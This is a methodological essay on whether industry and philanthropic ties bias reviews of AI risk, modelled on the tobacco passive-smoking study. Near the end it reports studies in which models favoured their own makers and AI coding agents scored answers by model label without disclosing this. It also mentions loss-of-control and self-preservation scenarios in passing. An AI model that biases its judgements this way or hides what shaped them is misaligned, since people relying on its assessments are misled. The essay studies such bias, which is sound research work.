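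| Strauss and colleagues | What do companies and universities study about AI safety? | Companies neglect risks that arise once products are in use | Social Science Research Council, University College London, O'Reilly Media | Sloan Foundation, Omidyar Network, McGovern Foundation | Funders |
| Swoboda and colleagues | Do three popular arguments against extinction risk succeed? | The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms rests on unproven premises | Mostly universities; one author at the Future of Life Institute | – | Employers |
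| Yampolskiy | Why do people doubt AI risk? | Their doubts are mostly mistaken and resemble science denial | University of Louisville | – | Employer |

A dash does not mean that a review had no outside funding.

Even a named funder can be hard to classify. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. An investigator could reasonably count its grants as either technology-industry money or independent support.

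In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the UN panel published no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review them in confidence. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the document establishing the UN panel gave no process for setting its rules of procedure. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that companies control the panel. They and their publisher also disclose their own connections. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the Omidyar Network has funded the site that published their criticism.

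### A single yes-or-no question

Barnes and Bero could sort most reviews by whether each review found passive smoking harmful. Sorting AI risk reviews the same way would show too little disagreement to study, because few serious reviewers could deny that AI does some harm. The United Nations panel describes sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks in which criminals used AI, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs.

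People disagree much more about whether AI could cause human extinction, but most of these reviews don't give a yes-or-no answer. Bengio and colleagues cover eight kinds of risk, including scams, cyberattacks, job losses and AI systems acting outside anyone's control. The evidence is much better for some of these risks than for others, and one label for the whole report would hide that. An assessor would also have to decide whether the UN panel's phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" counts as a yes.

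Labeling *AI Safety for Everyone* as reassuring or alarming could mislead readers, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not set out to judge how dangerous AI is. The largest group of papers they reviewed dealt with models that fail on noisy or unusual data, and only some of the papers reviewed discussed extinction. They argue that AI safety belongs with older kinds of safety engineering, such as aviation safety, and that people should stop treating it as mainly about extinction, though they write that extinction risks still need study. One assessor might call the review reassuring because it draws attention away from catastrophe, while another might call it alarming because it documents many ways for AI to fail.

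Assessors would also struggle with inconsistent terms. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably, often without defining them. A reviewer who rejects "existential risk" may be denying only that AI could kill everyone, or denying that it could cause any catastrophe.

Even successive editions of one review can address different questions. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition left these out to focus on risks from the most capable systems.

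The technology also changes. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Two reviewers of AI risk who disagree may therefore have judged different products, whereas tobacco smoke was much the same in 1995 as in 1981.

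### One industry that wants one answer

Every tobacco company gained if people believed passive smoking was harmless. AI companies can likewise gain if people believe AI is safe, since customers trust a safe product and legislators have less reason to restrict it. But AI companies can also gain from alarm. A warning that AI might overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Alarm can also lead to expensive safety rules, which a large company can afford more easily than a new competitor.

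In 2021 Yampolskiy compared AI developers with tobacco and oil companies and expected them to favour reassurance. He argued that people whose careers depend on AI would find it very difficult to accept that it might be unsafe. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other companies took a different position. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who doubted the more futuristic predictions and wanted to focus on current problems.

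Critics have suggested that the warnings were self-serving. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the growth. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that academics, politicians and others without the executives' interests signed the statement. These are good reasons to doubt that the warnings have benefited AI companies, though a company might still have hoped they would. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which has published open letters about the dangers of AI, so the paper has a possible conflict of interest too.

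Alarm about AI risk can also cost a company money. According to Tucker and colleagues, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic in June 2026 to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

Employees' opinions could make bias even harder to test for. Suppose many of an AI company's staff came to believe that nobody could safely release its strongest models. Their financial ties to the company would be about as close as anyone's, but their fears would threaten its sales. An investigator who expected ties to produce reassurance would count these employees as exceptions, while one who expected alarm would count them as confirmation. Unless the investigator predicts beforehand which way ties will push conclusions, almost any result will seem to show bias.

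A company may also welcome warnings about what future models might do but resist warnings about the chatbot it sells today. Classifying companies as "pro-alarm" or "pro-reassurance" would then fail too, and combining reviews of current and future models could hide both effects, much as the effects of rival sponsors nearly cancelled out in the reviews of diet drinks.

Philanthropic funding leans more clearly to one side. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. The funder was especially concerned that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. It called this danger speculative but worth preparing for, and told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns. Applicants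 did not have to promise a conclusion, but a scientist who considered the danger negligible would have had little reason to apply. This could lead to selective funding of researchers who are already worried about AI risk.

Some of the people behind this money also have ties to AI companies. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* says Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through a foundation that works closely with Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

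More such money may follow, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that people expect Coefficient Giving to be a main channel for donations from new Anthropic and OpenAI wealth. The Next Web notes that this money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the firms themselves donate it. A reviewer with a Coefficient Giving grant could therefore have ties both to a funder that takes AI risk seriously and, less directly, to people who grow richer as AI companies succeed.

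### Ties that outsiders can identify

Barnes and Bero identified tobacco ties for 31 reviews before most of the companies' internal documents became public. The best evidence of how hard it would be to identify industry ties for AI risk reviews comes from research on social media, where some AI companies also pay for academic work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals.

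They searched public records for funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, employment at those companies, and earlier papers written with their employees. An article had a "disclosable" tie if any author's connection fell within the journal's reporting period of three to five years. By this measure, 49% of the articles had ties (interval 43–55%). A reader could have identified ties from the article itself in only 20% of the articles. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules appeared to cover.

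Hidden ties on this scale would make a real association look weaker. Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews have company ties, and that 40 of those 50 reach a conclusion favourable to the companies, compared with 10 of the other 50. The odds ratio is 16. If an investigator can identify only 20 of the 50 reviews with ties, and 16 of those 20 are favourable, the investigator will count the other 30 as having no ties. The comparison group then has 34 favourable reviews out of 80, and the odds ratio falls to 5.4.

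Even the 49% is probably too low. For journal editors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could compare public records with CVs, which list grants that appear nowhere else. Only 14% (interval 5–25%) of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding statements or public lists of awards. But if Meta funded someone for seven years, one recorded year is enough to reveal the tie, so the true share of articles with ties need not be seven times as high. A tenth of the authors also accounted for 79% of company support, so many of the missing years probably belong to people whose ties were already known.

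Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found ties among 34% of the academic editors and 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. They estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones. They call the remaining fifth independent of industry "influence", which goes further than their data, because an earlier paper written with a Google employee counts as a tie but may not have influenced anything.

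The study did not test whether authors with ties reached different conclusions, but it found that company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern might suit the companies because it directs attention to users' behaviour, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the money changed what scientists studied or went to people already studying those topics. They have not released their data because it could not be adequately anonymised, so others can't check individual classifications.

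### Enough reviews on both sides

Of the passive-smoking reviews, 39 concluded "not harmful" and 67 did not. None of the six AI reviews in the table concludes that the risks are negligible. Swoboda and colleagues write that hardly any scholarly publications systematically defend a sceptical position on extinction. Sceptics have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces, blogs and social media posts.

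Yampolskiy sorted about 35 of the sceptics' objections into six categories, including claims that superintelligence is impossible, that people could always switch a dangerous system off and that other problems matter more. But he collected them in order to answer them, so using his survey as evidence of what sceptics conclude would be like relying on an anti-smoking campaigner's summary of the tobacco industry's case.

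If nearly every review reaches the same conclusion, ties can't predict much. Suppose 19 of 20 reviews with company ties and 19 of 20 without them judge the risk serious. The odds ratio would be 1, but with only one exception in each group, the estimate would be extremely uncertain. Including the sceptical blog posts would make the conclusions more varied, much as including the symposium proceedings did in 1998. It would also mix full reviews of the evidence with brief opinions, and an investigator would have to separate the effect of ties from the effect of format.

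Four of the six reviews also share authors or advisers. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two more panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of *AI Safety for Everyone*, belongs to the report's writing group, and Carina Prunkl, one of Swoboda's co-authors, is a lead writer. Counting the four reviews as separate judgements would exaggerate the evidence, as counting one consultant's conference papers separately would have done for tobacco.

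Large panels also make it hard to match a person's ties with that person's opinion. The UN panel states that its report represents a broad consensus and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for presenting a smooth consensus when its mandate includes documenting disagreement. The International AI Safety Report's advisers include Arvind Narayanan, and its writers include Sayash Kapoor. In a book they wrote together, they argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI. A count of reviews would still record the report as one entry, however much its contributors disagree.

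### Reviewers without a comparable stake

Some reviewers without tobacco-industry ties had campaigned against smoking, but most medical researchers could expect to keep their jobs whether or not passive smoking proved harmful. Far fewer AI researchers can expect to keep theirs regardless of how dangerous AI proves to be.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from technology companies. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics, 19 had received company grants or awards, 14 had not, and the other 16 had published too little about their funding to classify. Abdalla and Abdalla report a figure of 58%, which is 19 of the 33 with known funding. The true figure could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the other 16 had such money, to 71%, if all of them did.

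A broader definition of a tie leaves almost nobody for comparison. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company fellowships during graduate study and any past employment, including internships, 32 of the 33 professors with known histories had a tie. That would leave an investigator with one unaffiliated professor, plus 16 whose histories are not known well enough to classify. A narrower definition would restore the comparison group by including people who once depended on company money.

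Academics without company money may still have a stake in what a review concludes. Yampolskiy writes that senior researchers contacted those who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried it would affect research funding. Conversely, people who work for AI safety organisations need donors to believe the danger is serious, and specialists in bias or privacy compete with them for attention. Governments that support AI risk reviews also hope to profit from AI. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, a British minister writes that AI is transforming economies and should deliver prosperity for all.

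Critics of AI companies can have quite specific interests. Strauss and colleagues list copyright among the subjects that AI companies neglect. One of these researchers works at O'Reilly Media, a publisher that could benefit if AI companies had to pay more attention to copyright, though this doesn't make their finding wrong.

Even a reviewer with no stake has to rely on the available evidence, and AI companies produce a lot of it. Epidemiologists, by contrast, could ask people about their spouses' smoking without tobacco companies' permission. In their earlier article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies generate and control much of the data scientists need, and that company employees usually need approval before publishing. Tucker and colleagues similarly criticize the UN panel for drawing on developers' evidence about what AI can do while warning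 about developers assessing their own systems.

Strauss and colleagues compared the research published by five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability, and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies published fewer papers than the universities but received more citations, averaging 78 per paper compared with 22. The companies' safety research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release.

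Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses or effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but the universities' share was only 6%. The difference was larger for some subjects. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, though universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to accuracy, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They also devoted more of their research to safety in general, 16% compared with the universities' 12%.

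These figures come partly from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and they measure the papers' topics rather than their findings. They still suggest how a reviewer with no stake in the outcome could produce a lopsided review. Someone who summarised the most cited work would read a lot about how models behave in tests and much less about what happens to the people who use them.

### An answer that later evidence settles

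Dozens of studies eventually showed that passive smoking causes disease, so a later investigator could tell which reviewers had been wrong. Some questions about AI can have equally firm answers. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and researchers can count such cases. Predictions about whether AI systems will escape human control can't yet be checked this way, because they concern machines that don't exist yet.

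Waiting to see which reviews were right may not help. An AI catastrophe would show that the reviewers who dismissed the risk were wrong, but too late for that knowledge to be useful. If there were no catastrophe for ten years, reviewers who had warned of one could say that their warnings had led to better precautions, or that the dangerous systems had not arrived. The United Nations panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because the evidence may come too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

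A test of AI risk reviews could therefore find a strong association between ties and conclusions without showing who was biased. Suppose that 90% of reviewers with grants from safety philanthropies judged the extinction risk serious, compared with 40% of other reviewers. The grants might have made the first group too fearful, or the second group might be complacent. It's also possible that the people who had studied the subject longest became worried and then applied for grants. With tobacco, the evidence on passive smoking and disease ruled out a similar explanation, that the affiliated authors simply understood the subject better.

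### How far the Big Tobacco comparison goes

Several writers argue that technology companies are repeating what tobacco companies did. Abdalla and Abdalla named their paper after Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's secret recruitment of scientists. They compare how the two industries fund research to improve their image, influence universities, steer which questions scientists study and find sympathetic academics.

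Some of their evidence is suggestive. Leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with a current or recent job at a large technology company. But that may simply be because companies employ so many of the field's experts.

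Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more evidence, and that similar demands could delay rules on AI. One of their examples is an article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching policies. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI businesses, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

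This was a serious failure of disclosure, but it helps little in judging whether ties affect conclusions, because the other 12 authors signed the same article. Casper and colleagues also overstate one of the Abdallas' results by writing that the "large majority" of computer science faculty have had company funding or jobs. The Abdallas found this for 125 of 267 professors at four universities, or 47%, with another 119 unknown.

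Casper and colleagues invite readers to match three quotations to debates about tobacco, climate change and AI. The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show whether a demand for more evidence is reasonable. Demanding more evidence on passive smoking was reasonable in 1982 but no longer by 1995. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly, without relying on the tobacco comparison, that companies hold much of the relevant information, so a government that waits for evidence without requiring disclosure may never get it.

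The tobacco case was also unusually well documented. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that no lawsuit has produced comparable files on technology companies, and that they cannot prove the companies intended to influence academics. Some internal evidence has leaked, including documents described by Bak-Coleman and colleagues that four Meta employees gave Congress to support allegations that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. These documents concern social media and virtual reality, and don't show a company choosing the author of an AI risk review or rewriting its conclusion.

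Bak-Coleman and colleagues also give an example of how bias can arise without secrecy. In one study of Facebook's effect on well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a P value below 0.1. In a later collaboration on the 2020 American election, researchers used a stricter standard that adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They found that people who stopped using the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, and judged the result not significant, although it would have met the earlier standard. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the election study alone gives no reason for suspicion. But a company could apply a lenient standard to benefits and a strict one to harms, and a reviewer who recorded only "significant" or "not significant" would miss the difference.

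Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that harm from technology is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking, and that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm. They use the comparison to show researchers what to look for, which the tobacco documents do very well, and to draw on people's "negative gut reaction" to tobacco funding. In a test of AI risk reviews, that reaction could bias any assessor who knew which authors worked for AI companies.

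## Designing a test of AI risk reviews

Reviews of AI risk lack most of the conditions that made the tobacco result clear. An investigator can recreate some of them by replacing "Is AI dangerous?" with narrow questions whose answers are already known. Before reading any reviews, the investigator should publish those questions, the predicted effect of each kind of tie, the coding rules and the main analysis. Otherwise, the investigator could too easily settle on whichever question or definition gives a striking result.

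### Questions that events have settled

A good question names one thing AI might do and a date. The investigator can then compare what reviewers wrote before that date with what happened. These three would suit reviews from 2022 to 2025:

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Will people use general-purpose AI to find an unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software by January 2025? | Yes, in the database program SQLite |
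| Will a language model reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by November 2025? | Yes |
| Will general-purpose AI be able to break encryption by February 2026? | No |

The SQLite case comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the olympiad result from *Mathematics* (2025), a survey of AI in that field. In February 2025, *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* still described solving olympiad problems as a milestone that would be very impressive for AI systems to reach. On encryption, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current systems lack the precise numerical reasoning required.

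The encryption question matters because its answer is no. If every question were about something AI turned out to do, the reviewers who expected the most from AI would always look right. People who disagree about AI risk should propose the questions together, before anyone checks what the reviews predicted.

Many reviews will contain no forecast. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, first issued in May 2024, reported "no substantial evidence yet" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that favoured attackers. This described the evidence at the time, so the SQLite discovery did not prove it wrong. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) says these models were "not on a trajectory to replace mathematicians", but gives no date and does not define "replace". Coders therefore need four categories for each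 question: expected by the date, not expected by the date, uncertain, and no forecast.

Outsiders should be able to check the outcome too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems for testing models, so a FrontierMath score is a less independent measure than a repaired bug in public software.

Settled questions show which reviewers judged AI's progress correctly, but judging progress is only part of judging danger. A reviewer might have expected AI to find software flaws and still thought this would help defenders more than attackers. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update, describes this result but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

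### Recording ties and predicting their direction

A reporting checklist completed for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is a useful starting point. It covers research funding, joint projects, free access to models or computing power, current and former jobs, investments, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. The answers can be detailed; one researcher disclosed that a Swiss public grant had paid about $70 for access to models.

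The investigator should give each type of tie its own column, with dates, and predict which answer it favours:

| Tie | AI will soon find new software flaws | AI will soon win olympiad gold |
|---|---|---|
| Job at an AI developer | Unlikely | Likely |
| Shares or options in an AI developer | Unlikely | Likely |
| Research grant or fee from an AI developer | Unlikely | Likely |
| Free or early access to models, computing power or data | Unlikely | Likely |
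| Grant from an AI safety philanthropy | Likely | Likely |
| Job at an AI security firm | Likely | No prediction |

The reasoning is that AI developers gain when people think their models are clever but harmless. This is debatable, since a developer might also advertise a model's skill at finding flaws in order to sell it to defenders.

Security firms need their own row because their staff can profit from alarm about AI risks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has three authors who work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI systems. In an unusually frank disclosure, the paper says that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services.

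The test should count access to models as a tie even when no money changes hands, because a researcher who needs a company's data for the next project has a reason not to offend it. It should also record joint work separately. In their study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that earlier collaboration with company employees was the most common kind of tie and employment the least common, so an investigator who recorded only jobs would miss most ties.

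The main comparison should use only jobs, shares and direct payments from AI developers that began before the review appeared. The other ties can go into secondary comparisons, where a surprising result would be a reason for another study.

### What authors believed beforehand

Company ties might predict conclusions only because companies attract people who were never worried about AI. To check this, the investigator needs a measure of authors' earlier views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides one. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

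Answers to five of the statements tended to go together. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool agreed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An investigator could reverse the scores on the last two statements and average all five, so that a high score means an author sees AI as a tool.

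Comparing company-linked reviewers with everyone else could also be misleading. On the survey question of whether catastrophic risks are overstated, people in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.57. The gap between company-linked and other reviewers could therefore depend mainly on how many safety researchers are in the second group, so the investigator should report safety researchers separately.

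These averages are rough. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. The survey's statements are more useful to an investigator than its results.

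The timing of the questionnaire matters more than its choice of statements. If an author joined a company in 2022 and answers the questionnaire in 2026, the answers may reflect four years at the company. Adjusting for those answers could remove the effect the investigator is looking for. For existing reviews, coders should score what each author wrote before the first tie began, and leave the score blank if they find nothing relevant. For new reviews, authors can answer the questionnaire before they start work on the review.

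A dispute about immigration research shows how much such adjustments can matter. In an experiment, 71 research teams stated their views on immigration and then used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects than teams against it. An earlier analysis had found no such pattern after adjusting for the teams' statistical methods. Borjas and Breznau objected that the teams' views had affected their results through their choice of methods.

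But Borjas and Breznau's finding also depends on adjustments. According to a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl analysed the data in 84 ways and found a significant link in only three, all close to Borjas and Breznau's method. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that prior views bias research, but it is a good reason to choose one main analysis in advance. For AI risk reviews, that analysis should not adjust for which studies a reviewer cited, because choosing convenient studies is one way a tie could influence the conclusion.

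### Coding the conclusions

One person should extract every passage relevant to the question and replace the names of authors, employers, funders, companies and models with neutral labels such as "Company A". Two others should then classify the passages separately, without knowing about the ties. A third blinded coder should settle disagreements. The 1998 study used one of its own authors to help classify the conclusions, but a new test doesn't need to.

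Language models can do some of the coding. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to classify 6,858 quotations from 210 cognitive science articles by whether the author treated a type of mathematical model as a description of the brain or merely as a useful tool. The language models' agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.14 for the hedged categories in the middle. Reviews of AI risk contain many hedged passages, so people should code those.

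Kucuk and colleagues also found that high agreement can be misleading. One early set of instructions produced high agreement because the models nearly always picked the midpoint of a category. Others told the models which category to expect most often, and so pushed them all towards the same answer. The instructions for coding AI risk reviews should therefore not mention how many reviews the investigator expects to be reassuring.

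Average accuracy can hide errors that matter. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small models on tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. With plain instructions, the models' estimates of that share ranged from 28% to 44%, largely because they labelled too many tweets neutral. On hate speech, one model estimated the overall share correctly, at 43%, but missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. Larger models may do better, but testing this requires comparing their labels with human ones.

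Classification errors are most misleading when their rates differ between tied and independent authors. Suppose half the reviews in each group are reassuring, and a model identifies all of them in the tied group but misses 30% of them in the independent group. The investigator would record 50% of tied reviews and 35% of independent reviews as reassuring, an odds ratio of about 1.9, even though the groups do not differ.

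The choice of model and instructions can also determine the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 text-coding tasks from published studies. Even the best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. A researcher could have made 94% of nonexistent effects look significant by picking among the models and a few wordings of the instructions. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

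For a study of one or two hundred reviews, people should therefore code everything, and models should mainly help find the relevant passages. In a larger study, people could check 30 reviews from each of four groups, formed by whether the authors are tied or independent and whether the model labelled the review reassuring or not. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes a similar check, in which three people labelled 90 sentences, 30 from each category, without seeing the model's answers. The kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.60, which is probably too low for a study that depends on small differences.

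### When the coder's maker has a stake

A model from an AI company may be biased when it judges reviews about AI companies. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated stories about their own makers more favourably than other stories. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favouritism, the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. Finke and Casper found no such effect for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

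They also used models to grade the answers and hid which company's model had written each one. The graders showed no favouritism, which supports hiding names from any model that codes the reviews.

Telling a model to be fair is less reliable. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code scored answers higher when they were labelled with the name of an Anthropic model than with that of an OpenAI model. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, and the agents mostly did not disclose that the names had affected their scores.

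The investigator should use models from at least three companies, fix their versions and instructions in advance and publish each model's results separately. If the association appears with only one company's model, it probably comes from how that model codes the reviews.

### How many reviews the test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a two-sided 5% test, meaning that if there is no real difference, chance will produce a "significant" one in either direction 5% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of reassuring reviews in the two groups and p̄ is their average, the number of reviews needed in each group is:

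n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a comparison of 75% with 50%, p̄ is 0.625. The numerator is about 3.60 and the denominator is 0.0625, so n is 57.6, which rounds up to 58 reviews.

| Reassuring, tied against independent | Reviews needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 94% against 13%, as for tobacco | 5 |
| 75% against 50% | 58 |
| 25% against 13% | 167 |

The 5 is a rough figure because the formula is unreliable for such small groups. An exact calculation gives a test of that size about 76% power.

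These numbers would double if every author wrote two reviews and reached the same conclusion in both. The investigator should therefore count the eligible reviews that contain a forecast, and their distinct authors, before coding any conclusions. With 19 reviews in each group, the test could reliably detect a gap of 75% against 30%, but not a much smaller one.

### What hidden ties cost

Suppose 75 of 100 reviews by authors with company ties are reassuring, as are 50 of 100 reviews by independent authors. Suppose also that the investigator misses 60% of the ties, about the share that someone relying on the published articles would have missed in the social media research. The investigator would then count 60 tied reviews, 45 of them reassuring, as independent.

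| | Reassuring among reviews recorded as tied | Reassuring among reviews recorded as independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties found | 75 of 100 (75%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 3.0 |
| 60% of ties missed | 30 of 40 (75%) | 95 of 160 (59%) | 2.05 |

The odds ratio is still in the right direction, but the test's power drops from about 96% to 44%. To reach 80% power, the investigator would need about 450 reviews in all, compared with 116 if every tie were known. Searching harder for ties would probably take less work than finding another 334 reviews, which may not exist.

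The investigator can also estimate how many ties the main search missed by reading the CVs of a random sample of authors and asking them directly. If 60 of the 160 "independent" reviews turned out to have tied authors, and those reviews were reassuring as often as the ones with known ties, the investigator could subtract 45 reassuring reviews from the 95. This would leave 50 reassuring reviews out of 100, which is the correct figure. The correction fails if people who hide their ties write reassuring reviews more or less often than people who disclose them.

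### Reading the comparison

If tied authors are more reassuring about AI and software flaws, they may be protecting a company's interests, or they may simply doubt that AI will improve quickly. Their answers to the other questions help to separate these explanations:

| What tied authors expected more often than others | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, but no new software flaws | They favoured the answers that suited AI developers |
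| Olympiad gold and new software flaws, but no broken encryption | They knew more about what AI could do |
| All three | They overestimated AI in general |
| None of the three | They underestimated AI in general |

The first pattern would be closest to the tobacco result, because the tied authors would have been wrong in the direction that helped the companies. It would not show whether money changed their minds or companies chose people who already held those views. Three questions are also very few, so one surprising event could make a careful forecaster look inaccurate. A dozen would give a much better idea of whether the errors consistently favoured one side.

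A finding of no gap would be harder to interpret. If 60% of the reviews in each of two groups of 58 were reassuring, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 18 points either way. That would rule out a gap of 25 points if the investigator had found every tie. But if the comparison group contained as many hidden ties as in the example above, a recorded gap of 18 points could mean a true gap of about 29, so a 25-point gap would still be possible. Excluding gaps larger than 10 points would take about 185 reviews in each group, even with every tie known.

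Even a precise null result would not rule out AI companies' influence on reviews, because independent reviewers also rely on the companies' evidence.

### Following authors and drafts

Comparing each author's reviews before and after a first company grant controls for lasting differences between authors, such as training or temperament. The comparison also needs authors who never received such a grant, because new AI models may change everyone's opinion. If the share of reassuring reviews rose from 40% to 60% among funded authors and from 40% to 55% among the others, only 5 of the 20 percentage points could be due to the grant.

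Even those 5 points might have another cause, since some authors may have sought company money because their opinions were already changing. Finding no change would suggest that grants do not alter conclusions, but companies might still be funding people who already agree with them. Few authors have probably reviewed the same question both before and after their first grant, so this comparison may be too small to be conclusive.

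Another approach holds the question constant while the sponsors' interests vary. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three others. Three trials are too few to prove anything about that pair, but Oostrom combined many pairs.

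The equivalent for AI would be reviews comparing the safety of two companies' models, written by people with ties to one company or the other. If each group favoured its own company, general optimism about AI could not explain the difference. The result would not show how ties affect judgements of AI risk as a whole, since both groups might play down dangers common to both companies' models. Oostrom also found that unpublished trials were an important part of the explanation, so the investigator would need to ask whether either company had left reviews unpublished.

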